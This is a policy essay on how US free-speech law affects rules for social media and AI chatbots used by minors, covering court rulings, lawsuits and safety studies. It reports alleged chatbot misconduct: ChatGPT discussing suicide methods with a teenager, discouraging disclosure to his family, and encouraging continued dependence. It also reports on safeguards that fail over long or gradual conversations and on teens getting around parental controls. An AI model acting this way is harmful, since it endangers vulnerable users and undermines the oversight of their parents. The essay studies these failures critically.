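Most of the test cases come from California. Its Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022 covers online services that children are likely to use, and its 2024 law on addictive feeds, SB 976, covers mainly social media. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, challenged both. The rulings below are preliminary, because the courts have decided only whether California may enforce each rule while the lawsuits continue.

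| Rule for minors | Level | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts private by default | 1 | Enforceable |
| Number of "likes" hidden by default | 1 | Blocked |
| No dark patterns that lead children into harmful actions | 1 | Blocked |
| No personalised feed without a parent's consent | 2 | Enforceable |
| No notifications at certain hours by default | 2 | Blocked |
| Company must report on risks to children and plan to reduce them | None (documents) | Blocked |

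The four-level scale predicts how easily an inspector can check a rule, but not whether the rule is constitutional. Private accounts and hidden likes are both default settings in SB 976 that parents could change, but the courts treated them differently because of what each concealed.

In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, Judge Ryan Nelson (2025) wrote for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, which let the state's private-account rule for teenagers stand but blocked its rule on hiding likes. The court applied intermediate scrutiny to the private-account rule because a private account limits who can see a teenager's posts, whatever the posts are about. It applied strict scrutiny to the rule on hiding likes because that rule stops platforms from giving teenagers a specific piece of information, the number of people who liked a post. The court reasoned that California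 could have encouraged platforms to offer a voluntary filter instead.

### Risk reports and vague bans

The design code's report requirement failed for a different reason. Before launching a service, a company had to assess whether its design might expose children to "harmful, or potentially harmful, content" and make a timed plan to reduce the risk. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that this forced companies to give the government their opinions and made them "censors for the State". The court gave the example of a pupil who researches eating disorders for school and then sees more material on the subject. A company could not assess the risk to that pupil without deciding whether the material was harmful.

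That ruling could threaten SB 1119, California's chatbot law, which also relies on risk assessments. The state can reply that SB 1119 concerns how a company's own product behaves, not what other people have posted. This argument is stronger for risks such as constant notifications than for risks that a company can assess only by deciding which ideas are bad for children.

The dark-patterns ban failed because it was vague. It forbade designs that led children to do anything the company had reason to know was "materially detrimental" to their health or well-being. Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, accepted that some cases would be clear, such as using a child's data to connect the child with an abuser. But he found nothing in the law to tell companies whether sleep loss, distraction or hurt feelings would count. The ruling also continued to block restrictions on the use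 of children's data. Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026) describes the blocked provisions as among the law's most consequential.

California could fix the law's wording fairly easily. *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech’s Campaign for Broad Immunity*, by EPIC, a privacy group that took part in the case, points out that the judges objected to the wording and did not find that a ban on manipulation burdened speech. A rule that refusing must take no more clicks than accepting would leave little doubt about what it requires.

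### When an algorithm expresses something

The dispute over personalised feeds goes back to *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about Florida and Texas laws that limited platforms' power to moderate posts. The Court said that a platform expresses itself when it removes or demotes posts under its own standards, much as a newspaper does when it chooses what to print. It did not decide whether a platform also expresses itself when it uses algorithms that "respond solely to how users act online".

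*Moody* also made it harder to defeat a whole law before anyone enforces it. A challenger must show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones, which requires evidence about everyone the law covers. NetChoice challenged California's feed rule as a whole and lost because it lacked this evidence. Techdirt's *Judge Says Florida’s Social Media Law Is “Literally Impossible” To Obey* (2026) reports that the Florida law is still heading for trial two years after *Moody*.

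Meta, TikTok and Google then sued separately and gave details of their own algorithms. District Judge Edward Davila refused to block the rule in August 2026 (*Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*). The companies argued that, through their feeds, they were in effect telling each user "we think you will find this interesting". Davila replied that the user's past behaviour, not the company, determined what "this" was. On this reasoning, a platform does not express an opinion about cats by showing someone cat videos. It does express an opinion when it bans hate speech, but SB 976 does not restrict such bans.

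Other courts have been stricter about design rules. A federal judge in Virginia blocked daily time limits on minors' social media use in February 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Virginia’s social media time-limit law for minors blocked* (2026). California can still enforce a default limit of one hour a day, but only on the personalised feed. The difference suggests that a state is safer restricting one feature than access to the whole service. Another judge blocked an Arkansas ban on features that platforms know to be harmful, as Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025) reports.

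The law is still changing. In June 2026 the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, upheld Ohio's restrictions on minors' use of social media. Masnick and Gellis, in *netchoice*, attribute the decision to moral panic. In November Meta, Google and TikTok sued to block a new California law that would deny infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendations to users under 16. Lecher (2026) reports in *California’s new teen social media law challenged in court* that some critics had called the law effectively a ban on social media for teenagers.

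### Whether a chatbot's reply is speech

These cases concern platforms that arrange other people's words, whereas a chatbot writes its own. The best-known ruling on that difference came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit Megan Garcia brought after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide following long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's replies. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway said she was not prepared to hold that the replies were speech at that stage, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. She also allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech.

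Conway's ruling left the question open, and no appeals court reviewed it. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* reports that Google and Character.AI settled suits, including Garcia's, in January 2026.

FIRE, a free-speech group, argues that a chatbot's replies don't lose protection because a machine wrote them. It says the protection belongs to the developer who designed the chatbot and the user who chose the prompt. This argument seems likely to succeed for most ordinary replies, since if the number of likes on a post is speech, a paragraph about the causes of the First World War probably is too.

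How a company builds its chatbot may also affect its free-speech claim. Nelson wrote that the more an algorithm carries out human editorial directions, the more likely it is to be expressive. A company that deliberately writes a blunt, opinionated personality for its chatbot would therefore have a stronger claim than one whose chatbot learned to flatter from users' thumbs-up clicks. The second chatbot resembles Davila's feed, which reflected what users already wanted. But the comparison may not persuade a court, because a feed only sorts posts, while a chatbot's compliment is a sentence with a meaning even if the company never intended it.

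In July 2026 xAI directly challenged a law on AI outputs, suing to block Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which produces nude images of people. Masnick and Gellis, in *strict scrutiny*, condemn these tools but consider the law so broad that it is clearly unconstitutional. The case could show how precisely a state must define a forbidden output, even one that few people would defend.

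### Product liability and Section 230

A person harmed by a chatbot can sue under existing law. Under product liability law, a company can owe damages for a dangerously defective design or for failing to warn of a known risk. According to Public Knowledge, the families in *Garcia* and in the case over Adam Raine's death made both claims and also alleged negligence and deceptive marketing. Conway let Garcia's product claims proceed only where they concerned defects in the app, such as missing age checks, rather than the ideas its characters expressed.

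Product liability suits don't require anyone to draft a rule in advance, because a jury decides whether a particular design was unreasonably dangerous. But they come only after harm has happened, a settlement sets no standard for other companies, and the First Amendment limits damages as well as statutes. A company might also respond more drastically than a legislature would. After Garcia sued Character.AI, the company eventually stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations.

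Section 230, which shields platforms from liability for what third parties post, is another obstacle to claims against social media companies. Some design claims have still reached juries. In 2026, a New Mexico jury found against Meta, and a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive design. Jury verdicts do not bind other courts, and an appeals court can still rule that Section 230 or the First Amendment barred such claims.

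Chatbot companies have a weaker claim to Section 230 because their own product generates the reply. They could argue that a model draws on other people's writing and responds to a user's prompt. Public Knowledge thinks Section 230 does not cover generative AI but notes that others disagree. The companies' two main defences are also hard to combine, because the First Amendment defence is strongest if a reply is the company's own expression, while Section 230 applies only if the information came from someone else.

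State attorneys general are pursuing similar claims. Kentucky was the first state to sue over an AI chatbot, and its case against Character.AI challenges the app's human-like design, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). Florida has sued OpenAI, and Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, expects other plaintiffs to copy its complaint and legislators to draw ideas from it. On 14 October 2026, eight more states sued OpenAI. Many of their allegations resemble claims that Meta settled in August, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*.

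### Four clauses put to the test

The following predictions, which are not settled law, apply the social media rulings to chatbots and assume that courts will treat a chatbot's replies as speech. The clauses are listed from least to most vulnerable to a free-speech challenge.

| Clause | Closest ruling | Main weakness | Safer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory limit | Personalised feeds (enforceable) | May single out certain topics | Cover everything from earlier sessions |
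| Break reminder | Colorado's health notices (blocked) | Makes the company speak | State only how long the user has been chatting |
| Ban on stated opinions | Hidden likes (blocked) | Forbids a kind of message | Offer an opinion-free setting |
| Ban on flattery | Hidden likes and dark patterns (both blocked) | Forbids a kind of message and is vague | Ban false praise used to sell something |

A memory limit looks safest because, like the feed rule, it restricts how a company uses personal data and leaves the chatbot free to discuss any subject. The user can also repeat anything the chatbot is barred from recalling. The companies' best precedent is *Sorrell v. IMS Health*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using data on doctors' prescriptions in their marketing. Davila distinguished *Sorrell*, reasoning that marketing is speech but a personalised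 feed is not. A chatbot's reply seems closer to marketing, so a court would probably apply at least intermediate scrutiny.

New York's version is riskier than it needs to be because it covers only health and personal information, so a company could argue that it singles out speech by topic. A rule requiring the chatbot to erase its entire memory after twelve hours would be more neutral and easier to follow, but it would also delete useful information, such as a user's progress in algebra.

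Whether a required break reminder survives a free-speech challenge depends on its wording. In November 2025 a federal judge applied strict scrutiny and blocked a Colorado requirement that social media companies tell minors about the health effects of using their products (Mealey's, *Colo. Federal Judge Grants NetChoice Injunctive Relief In Social Media Law Dispute*, 2025). Colorado has appealed. NetChoice (2026) relies on that ruling in its suit against Minnesota's warning labels, and in November 2026 it also sued New York over warnings that the state wrote (Foster, *NetChoice Sues New York*, 2026).

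Courts are more lenient when a state requires a business to disclose plain, undisputed facts about its own product. A notice that the user is talking to AI, or has been chatting for three hours, should meet that test. A warning that long chats can damage mental health is much more vulnerable to a legal challenge, because the evidence is disputed. A state could lock the app for ten minutes instead of requiring a message, but that would restrict access to speech, as Virginia's time limits did.

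The ban on opinions closely resembles the rule on likes. If California cannot stop platforms from showing teenagers how many likes a photograph received, New York will struggle to stop chatbots from giving them opinions, such as which of two paragraphs is better. Whether a reply breaks the ban depends on its content, although the state could argue that the ban is neutral because it covers opinions on every subject. A court would probably also ask why an optional setting would not be enough.

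A ban on flattery has the same problem and is vaguer. Smith's ruling suggests that judges will reject a rule that leaves companies guessing which kind remarks count as flattery. A narrower ban on false praise used to sell an upgrade would be easier to defend, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech. The state could also require companies to publish how often their chatbot sides with both people in the same dispute. That would still compel speech, but companies would be reporting a measurement rather than an opinion about harm.

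A rule against pleading with users to stay might hold up better in court than either ban. The Supreme Court has treated some restrictions on solicitation, meaning speech that asks for something, as content-neutral even though officials must read the words to enforce them. "Please don't go" is a request regardless of the conversation's topic. No ruling discussed here has applied that reasoning to a chatbot, and it would not cover a teaser such as "one more thing".

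### The user's right to listen

The First Amendment also protects the right to receive information, and minors share that right. A 15-year-old who wants a chatbot's frank opinion of a poem could object to a ban on chatbots giving opinions, even if the company had no speech rights of its own. Public Knowledge makes a similar objection to laws that keep minors off chatbots entirely, because teenagers would lose educational and creative uses along with the harmful ones.

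Davila answered this objection by saying that teenagers could still search for any video the feed no longer offered them. That answer works well for a memory limit or a default that parents can change, but badly for the ban on opinions, because no search or setting would get the 15-year-old an opinion from that chatbot. Pointing to friends, teachers and books would probably not help the state, since courts do not normally let a government close one source of lawful speech just because others exist.

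Adults can also object, because New York makes them prove their age before they can use a chatbot without restrictions. In the Texas case, the Supreme Court said adults have no right to avoid age verification, but that case concerned pornography. Smith's ruling also helps New York somewhat. It lifted the block on California's age-estimation rule, partly because a company could skip the estimate by giving every user the privacy protections meant for children. New York offers companies a similar choice, but its restricted version changes what the chatbot says as well as how it handles data.

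### How European law differs

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects freedom of expression and information but allows restrictions that are necessary and proportionate. European law does not presume that a content rule is invalid, so legislators have less reason to present one as a design rule. The proposed KIDS Act can therefore openly target replies that foster emotional dependency. In an American court, the phrase "likely to create emotional dependencies" would probably face the same vagueness objection as "materially detrimental".

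EU law forbids governments to make platforms monitor everything their users post, and when the European Commission proposed the Digital Services Act, it said platforms should not have a duty to remove harmful but lawful content. Keller used to defend the act as a law about systems, but became less confident of that after Commissioner Thierry Breton invoked it in a letter to X about the risks of its interview with Donald Trump. A broad duty to reduce risk can therefore be used against lawful speech in Europe too, depending on who enforces it.

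## Design rules and content rules applied to the same cases

A rule that survives a constitutional challenge may still fail to prevent the harm that prompted it. One can compare content rules with design rules by applying both to the same harm and asking what each would have changed, what burdens it would have imposed and how a regulator would prove a breach. Content rules have the longer record with chatbots because companies adopted their own before legislatures did.

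### How well content safeguards hold

According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company has trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with empathy. Separate software, called a classifier, blocks replies that break the rules. When a user expresses suicidal intent, ChatGPT is supposed to refer them to a crisis line. The company conceded that these safeguards work best in short exchanges. ChatGPT might suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that OpenAI's rules prohibit.

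Single-question tests miss this weakness. According to OpenAI figures cited in the *First Amended Complaint* in the lawsuit over Adam Raine's death, GPT-4o scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions when asked one question at a time, but 73.5% over several rounds of conversation. The longer tests may also have contained harder questions. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), three freely available models usually gave safe replies to the first harmful request, but the rate of safe replies fell as low as 15% as the user kept pressing.

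OpenAI has since reported that the share of replies about suicide that met its own standard rose from 77% to 91% in 2025, and that the updated model was over 95% reliable in longer conversations, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) also describes safety summaries, short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into later ones for a limited time. The company says its updates improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. It gives no starting rate, so that could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

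Independent researchers have found a weakness that these figures do not capture. In *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested what happens when people reveal distress a little at a time. With three mental health support workers in London, they wrote a 21-message conversation about everyday tasks such as cooking and texting a friend. They then added five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, none of them a crisis alone. In one version all five signs came in the last message, and in the other they were spread over the conversation. The support workers decided how strong a response each scenario needed, from gently suggesting help to putting the task aside.

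| Model | Suggested some support: signs together | Suggested some support: signs spread out | Met the workers' standard: signs together | Met the workers' standard: signs spread out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 99% | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 91% | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 71% | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 96% | 31% | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 100% | 68% | 39% | 6% |
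| Llama 4 Maverick | 94% | 57% | 26% | 4% |

The support workers expected almost the same response in both versions. An Anthropic model graded the replies, which might seem to favour the two Claude models, but its verdicts closely matched a researcher's on a sample of 80. The researchers tested the models without the system prompts and filters that companies add to their products, so ChatGPT itself may do better than GPT-5.5 did here.

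Peart and colleagues point out that the crisis laws in California and New York apply only when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm. None of the signs in their test was a stated plan to die. A company could probably obey both laws and still ignore most of what these users revealed.

### What happened in a version for teenagers

In August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of instructions, filters and controls for users aged 13 to 17. Common Sense Media's report *ChatGPT for Teens* draws on more than 4,000 prompts that testers ran before and after the launch. ChatGPT followed its ban on sexual roleplay and refused every romantic or sexual scene the testers requested. It was less reliable at detecting requests that only implied a romance. When a tester asked "Are you cheating on me?", it answered in the role of a partner.

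Psychiatrists had judged in advance that 201 of the prompts called for a referral. The share of replies to these prompts that named a crisis line fell from 33% before the launch to 23% afterwards, and from 88% to 77% on suicide and self-harm. The share that urged the teenager to tell a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the new teen settings did not necessarily cause the drop in crisis-line referrals.

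Follow-up questions also became rarer. Before the launch, nearly every reply to these 201 prompts contained a question, often a safety check such as whether the teenager felt faint. Afterwards, only 13% did. JCOTS wants follow-up questions turned off by default because they prolong conversations. A law that did this without an exception for emergencies could remove the same safety checks.

### Four cases

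The next table lists the most promising design rule and content rule for each of four kinds of harm, along with the evidence that would prove a breach.

| Case | Content rule | Proof of a breach | Design rule | Proof of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal teenager | No encouragement or information on methods; address the danger first | One message | Impersonal manner and parental controls by default | Settings on a new account |
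| Dependent adult | No claims to miss or need the user | One message, but most replies would be lawful | Neutral goodbyes; no unprompted messages by default | Test goodbyes; settings |
| Wrong medical answer | No plan for stopping a critical drug without the prescriber | Test questions checked by a pharmacist | Working links and a reminder to verify | A look at the screen |
| Covert promotion | Label every paid recommendation | Contracts and payments | Published log of instructions | The log compared with internal records |

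#### A suicidal teenager

Adam Raine was 16 when he died in April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT regularly the previous September, mostly for schoolwork. His parents allege that it became his closest confidant, discussed suicide methods with him and discouraged him from letting his family find out.

They also allege that OpenAI weakened its content rule. ChatGPT originally refused to discuss self-harm. According to the complaint, OpenAI replaced that rule in May 2024 with instructions to let users feel heard and never "change or quit the conversation", and in February 2025 it removed suicide from its list of disallowed content. OpenAI's software allegedly flagged 377 messages in Adam's chats for self-harm, 23 of them with over 90% confidence, but never ended a conversation.

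OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he reported having had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025)). The case is part of a group of lawsuits in San Francisco that numbered 33 by 1 December 2026 (The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026)). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* reports that the families are still waiting to learn whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

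Both sides' accounts could be true. A chatbot can refer someone to help 100 times and still give a dangerous answer in between, so a law that required only referrals might have changed nothing. A ban on encouragement and information about methods would directly cover the alleged exchanges. A single message would prove the breach, and the flags would help show that the company had warning. OpenAI already trained its models not to give self-harm instructions, so the law would mainly add a penalty large enough to make the company test that training in long conversations.

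Besides a ban, the parents ask the court to order refusals that users cannot get around, an automatic end to any conversation about suicide methods, and reports to parents when a minor expresses suicidal thoughts. These measures would also affect people who are in no danger. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.15% of users, or 1,500 in every million, show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. Suppose a classifier flags 95% of them and 1% of everyone else. For every million users, it would flag 1,425 who were at risk and 9,985 who were not, so about seven in eight flags would be false.

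Better software would reduce that problem. A layered system in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) produced practically no false alarms for self-harm in tests, though it wrongly flagged about 7% of conversations for harm to others. But even when an alarm is correct, ending the conversation may leave someone alone at the worst moment. For the most serious cases, the support workers who advised Peart and colleagues wanted the chatbot to put the task aside and deal with the danger, which requires it to keep talking.

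Telling parents can also be dangerous. One of the invented teenagers in Common Sense Media's tests lived with an abusive father and wrote that he would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. A reporting rule should therefore let a trained person choose a different adult to notify.

A more basic problem with ChatGPT's existing alerts is that they can fail to arrive. Testers discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders explicitly for up to an hour on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no parent received an alert. OpenAI says accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, but some of these accounts had been linked that long. Parents did receive alerts for two accounts that testers had used for weeks. Common Sense Media has seen mental health apps for teenagers prompt a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes of the first disclosure, so faster alerts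 are possible.

Design rules might have made Adam less attached to ChatGPT. According to the complaint, its memory was on by default, he never changed the setting, and by March he averaged 3.7 hours a day on it. An impersonal default might have led him to confide less, and parental controls might have shown his family how much he was using it. Neither would have stopped ChatGPT from giving a dangerous answer when he asked for one.

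A badly drafted design rule could weaken safeguards. New York's memory rule has no exception for safety, so it could stop OpenAI from using its safety summaries with minors. ChatGPT might then have to respond to a teenager without considering that they mentioned suicide the day before. When someone is in acute danger, the content rule has to take priority, and the design rules must not prevent companies from following it.

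#### An adult who comes to depend on harmless replies

A recently divorced man might talk every evening to a chatbot that is kind, remembers his day and never tells him anything false. If he had stopped phoning his brother after a year of this, a regulator could still read every reply without finding one to prohibit.

When a tester posing as a teenager told ChatGPT that friends were worried about how much they talked to it, the chatbot took the worry seriously but added, "You don't have to stop talking to me." That sentence might reassure one person and keep another from cutting back, so banning it would make little sense. More broadly, Common Sense Media noticed that ChatGPT reliably suggested talking to a trusted adult when the risk came from another person, but rarely when it came from the teenager's relationship with ChatGPT.

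Design rules suit this case better because they apply every evening, whatever the chatbot says. Neutral goodbyes and an end to unprompted messages would make it easier for the man to stop when he wants to, with almost no downside for other users. An impersonal default is a harder choice. The month-long experiment by Kirk and colleagues suggests it would make him less attached, but not that it would make him happier, and he might lose the one conversation he looks forward to.

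He could also turn the warmer version back on, as any adult is entitled to do and the most attached users probably would. A company can still train its chatbot to encourage other relationships. OpenAI reports that the share of replies meeting its standard on emotional dependence rose from 50% to 97% in 2025. It wrote that standard and measured its own compliance, but the size of the change suggests that a level 3 rule, enforced with outside tests, could achieve something that defaults cannot.

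Lawsuits are unlikely to settle how far a company is responsible for this kind of harm, because they usually include more dramatic allegations. Paul Hebert sued OpenAI in May 2026 over several months of alleged psychological harm. Tech Observer reports that he also alleges the company ignored four notifications about suicide, so a court could rule for him without deciding whether harmless replies alone can make a product defective.

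#### A confident wrong medical answer

Two lawsuits against OpenAI illustrate why it matters whether legislators can specify the dangerous answer in advance. In one, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). In the other, a Florida pastor alleges that bad advice from ChatGPT led him to delay care until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*).

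A content rule could address the first. Doctors could list the drugs that are dangerous to stop suddenly, and the law could forbid chatbots from planning a dose reduction for them without involving the prescriber. An inspector would ask the chatbot about each drug many times and have a pharmacist check the replies. The state bans on posing as a health professional might not help, since a chatbot can write a reduction schedule without claiming to have a licence.

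No list could cover the pastor's case, because almost any symptom can be harmless in one person and serious in another. A ban on wrong answers would be impossible to obey, and banning medical answers altogether would hurt people who have nowhere else to ask. Peart and colleagues cite a survey in which 19% of American adults who had used AI for health information said the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason.

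Links and reminders to verify would apply to every medical question, including the ones nobody foresaw. They are easy to inspect, but people in the experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues opened a link only about a quarter of the time. A frightened patient might check more often, or might accept a reassuring answer without checking. The content rule gives stronger protection, but only against a short list of known dangers.

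#### Covert promotion

If a hotel chain pays a chatbot company to recommend its rooms, users need to know about the payment. A law can require a label on every paid recommendation, which is a content rule because the duty depends on what the reply contains. The label would cost honest companies little. Even Ambrose, who opposes most restrictions on content, supports disclosure of paid content. A regulator could prove a breach from the contract, without judging whether the hotel was any good.

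Defaults can limit how closely a promotion is tailored to the user, but they cannot show the user that someone paid for it. Common Sense Media found personalised advertising switched on by default in the new teen accounts it created, although OpenAI's help pages say teenagers will not see ads. Turning that setting off would protect privacy but would not remove a covertly sponsored recommendation.

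A hidden political instruction is different because there may be no payment to disclose, and American courts would probably strike down a ban on political opinions. Design rules work better here because if a company had to publish a dated log of its chatbot's instructions, keeping one secret would be a breach whatever opinion it favoured. In the British experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, showing people a chatbot's instructions roughly halved the chatbot's influence.

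Neither kind of rule would catch a political slant that came from training without anyone intending it. There would be no contract or instruction to find. Even if outside tests detected the slant, the law would have to set a limit on how much is allowed.

### A general duty of care

Some campaigners favor a duty of care over having legislators choose a rule for each harm. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) calls on Congress to require chatbot companies to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harms to minors. Companies would demonstrate this by testing their products for children's safety and publishing the results. The duty would cover both chatb
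ots' replies and their features, and courts could enforce it when a child was harmed.

The group argues that companies can abandon voluntary commitments when they conflict with growth, and that existing lawsuits come too late. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Disney is opening the bidding at $20 million for a licence to its technology and hiring many of its staff, so the product may continue after the company that families accuse of harming their children is gone. That is a good reason to require tests before launch instead of relying on damages afterwards.

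Americans for Responsible Innovation also says that a duty of care would probably have led OpenAI to find the weak crisis responses in ChatGPT for Teens before launch. This is less certain, because OpenAI was already testing how its models handled suicide, and its published results were improving. GPT-5.5 suggested some support every time when Peart and colleagues put all the signs in one message, but met the support workers' standard only 3% of the time when they spread the signs out. A company that chose the first test could publish an excellent score in good faith. Under the duty, an outside body would need to choose the tests, including some with long conversations and gradual disclosure.

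A broad duty is also hardest on small developers. Public Knowledge raises this objection to the AI LEAD Act, a federal bill on product liability. If an AI system caused harm, its developer would have to prove that it had adopted a reasonable alternative design or that none existed. OpenAI could afford to defend such claims, but a few engineers who release a free model could not, and they have little control over what other people build with it. Scaling the duty to the number of users would partly address this objection.

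### Transparency and parental controls

Ambrose would leave most decisions about children's use of chatbots to parents. Companies would offer clear controls over time, privacy and content, and the law would set no time limits or rules against sycophancy. But Ambrose also asks legislators to address children's conversations about suicide.

The details of these controls matter, because teenagers can get around ChatGPT's current ones. Parents can set Quiet Hours, when the app shuts down, but a teenager can avoid them by changing their device's time zone. Study Hours are supposed to make ChatGPT teach instead of giving answers, but a teenager can get around this by deleting a short prefix from a message. When testers did so, ChatGPT completed every assignment they gave it. Teenagers can also unlink a parent's account at any time.

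A law could require parental controls that a child cannot remove so easily, and an inspector could test this in an afternoon. But the controls would still depend on an attentive parent, and many parents underestimate how much their children use chatbots. Some children are in danger from the parent who would hold the controls. Parental controls also would not protect the divorced man in the second case, because he is an adult.

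### What age assurance costs

Design rules for minors protect only the minors a company identifies. OpenAI says it can estimate age from signals such as the topics people discuss and the times of day they use ChatGPT. Testers posing as young teenagers sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days from accounts registered to 19-year-olds. They talked about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and some said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged their age in its replies but never switched an account to the teen version.

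A more sensitive age estimator would catch more children but inconvenience more adults. Suppose an app has a million users, a tenth of them minors, and its software misses 10% of the minors and mistakes 5% of the adults for minors. It would leave 10,000 children in the adult version and put 45,000 adults in the restricted version, where they would make up a third of its users. ChatGPT sends misclassified adults to an outside identity-checking service, so they can also lose privacy.

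Ambrose proposes a less burdensome system, a "child flag" that parents could turn on when they set up a device. Apps with age-restricted material would have to check for the flag, and users without it would not have to prove their age. The flag would not help a child whose parents never turned it on, or who used an adult's old phone. Public Knowledge would keep age checks but confine them to high-risk features such as erotic chat.

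Legislators can avoid much of the burden of age checks by choosing rules that suit everyone. Adults also benefit from a neutral goodbye, a label on paid recommendations and a proper response in a crisis, so none of these needs an age check. Legislators could then require checks only for things that adults may reasonably want and children should not have, such as sexual roleplay or a companion designed to seem in love.

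A company should also have to act on what it already knows about a user's age. According to the Raines' complaint, ChatGPT's memory had recorded that Adam was 16. A law that applied whenever a user had told the chatbot their age would have covered him without an identity check or an age estimate.
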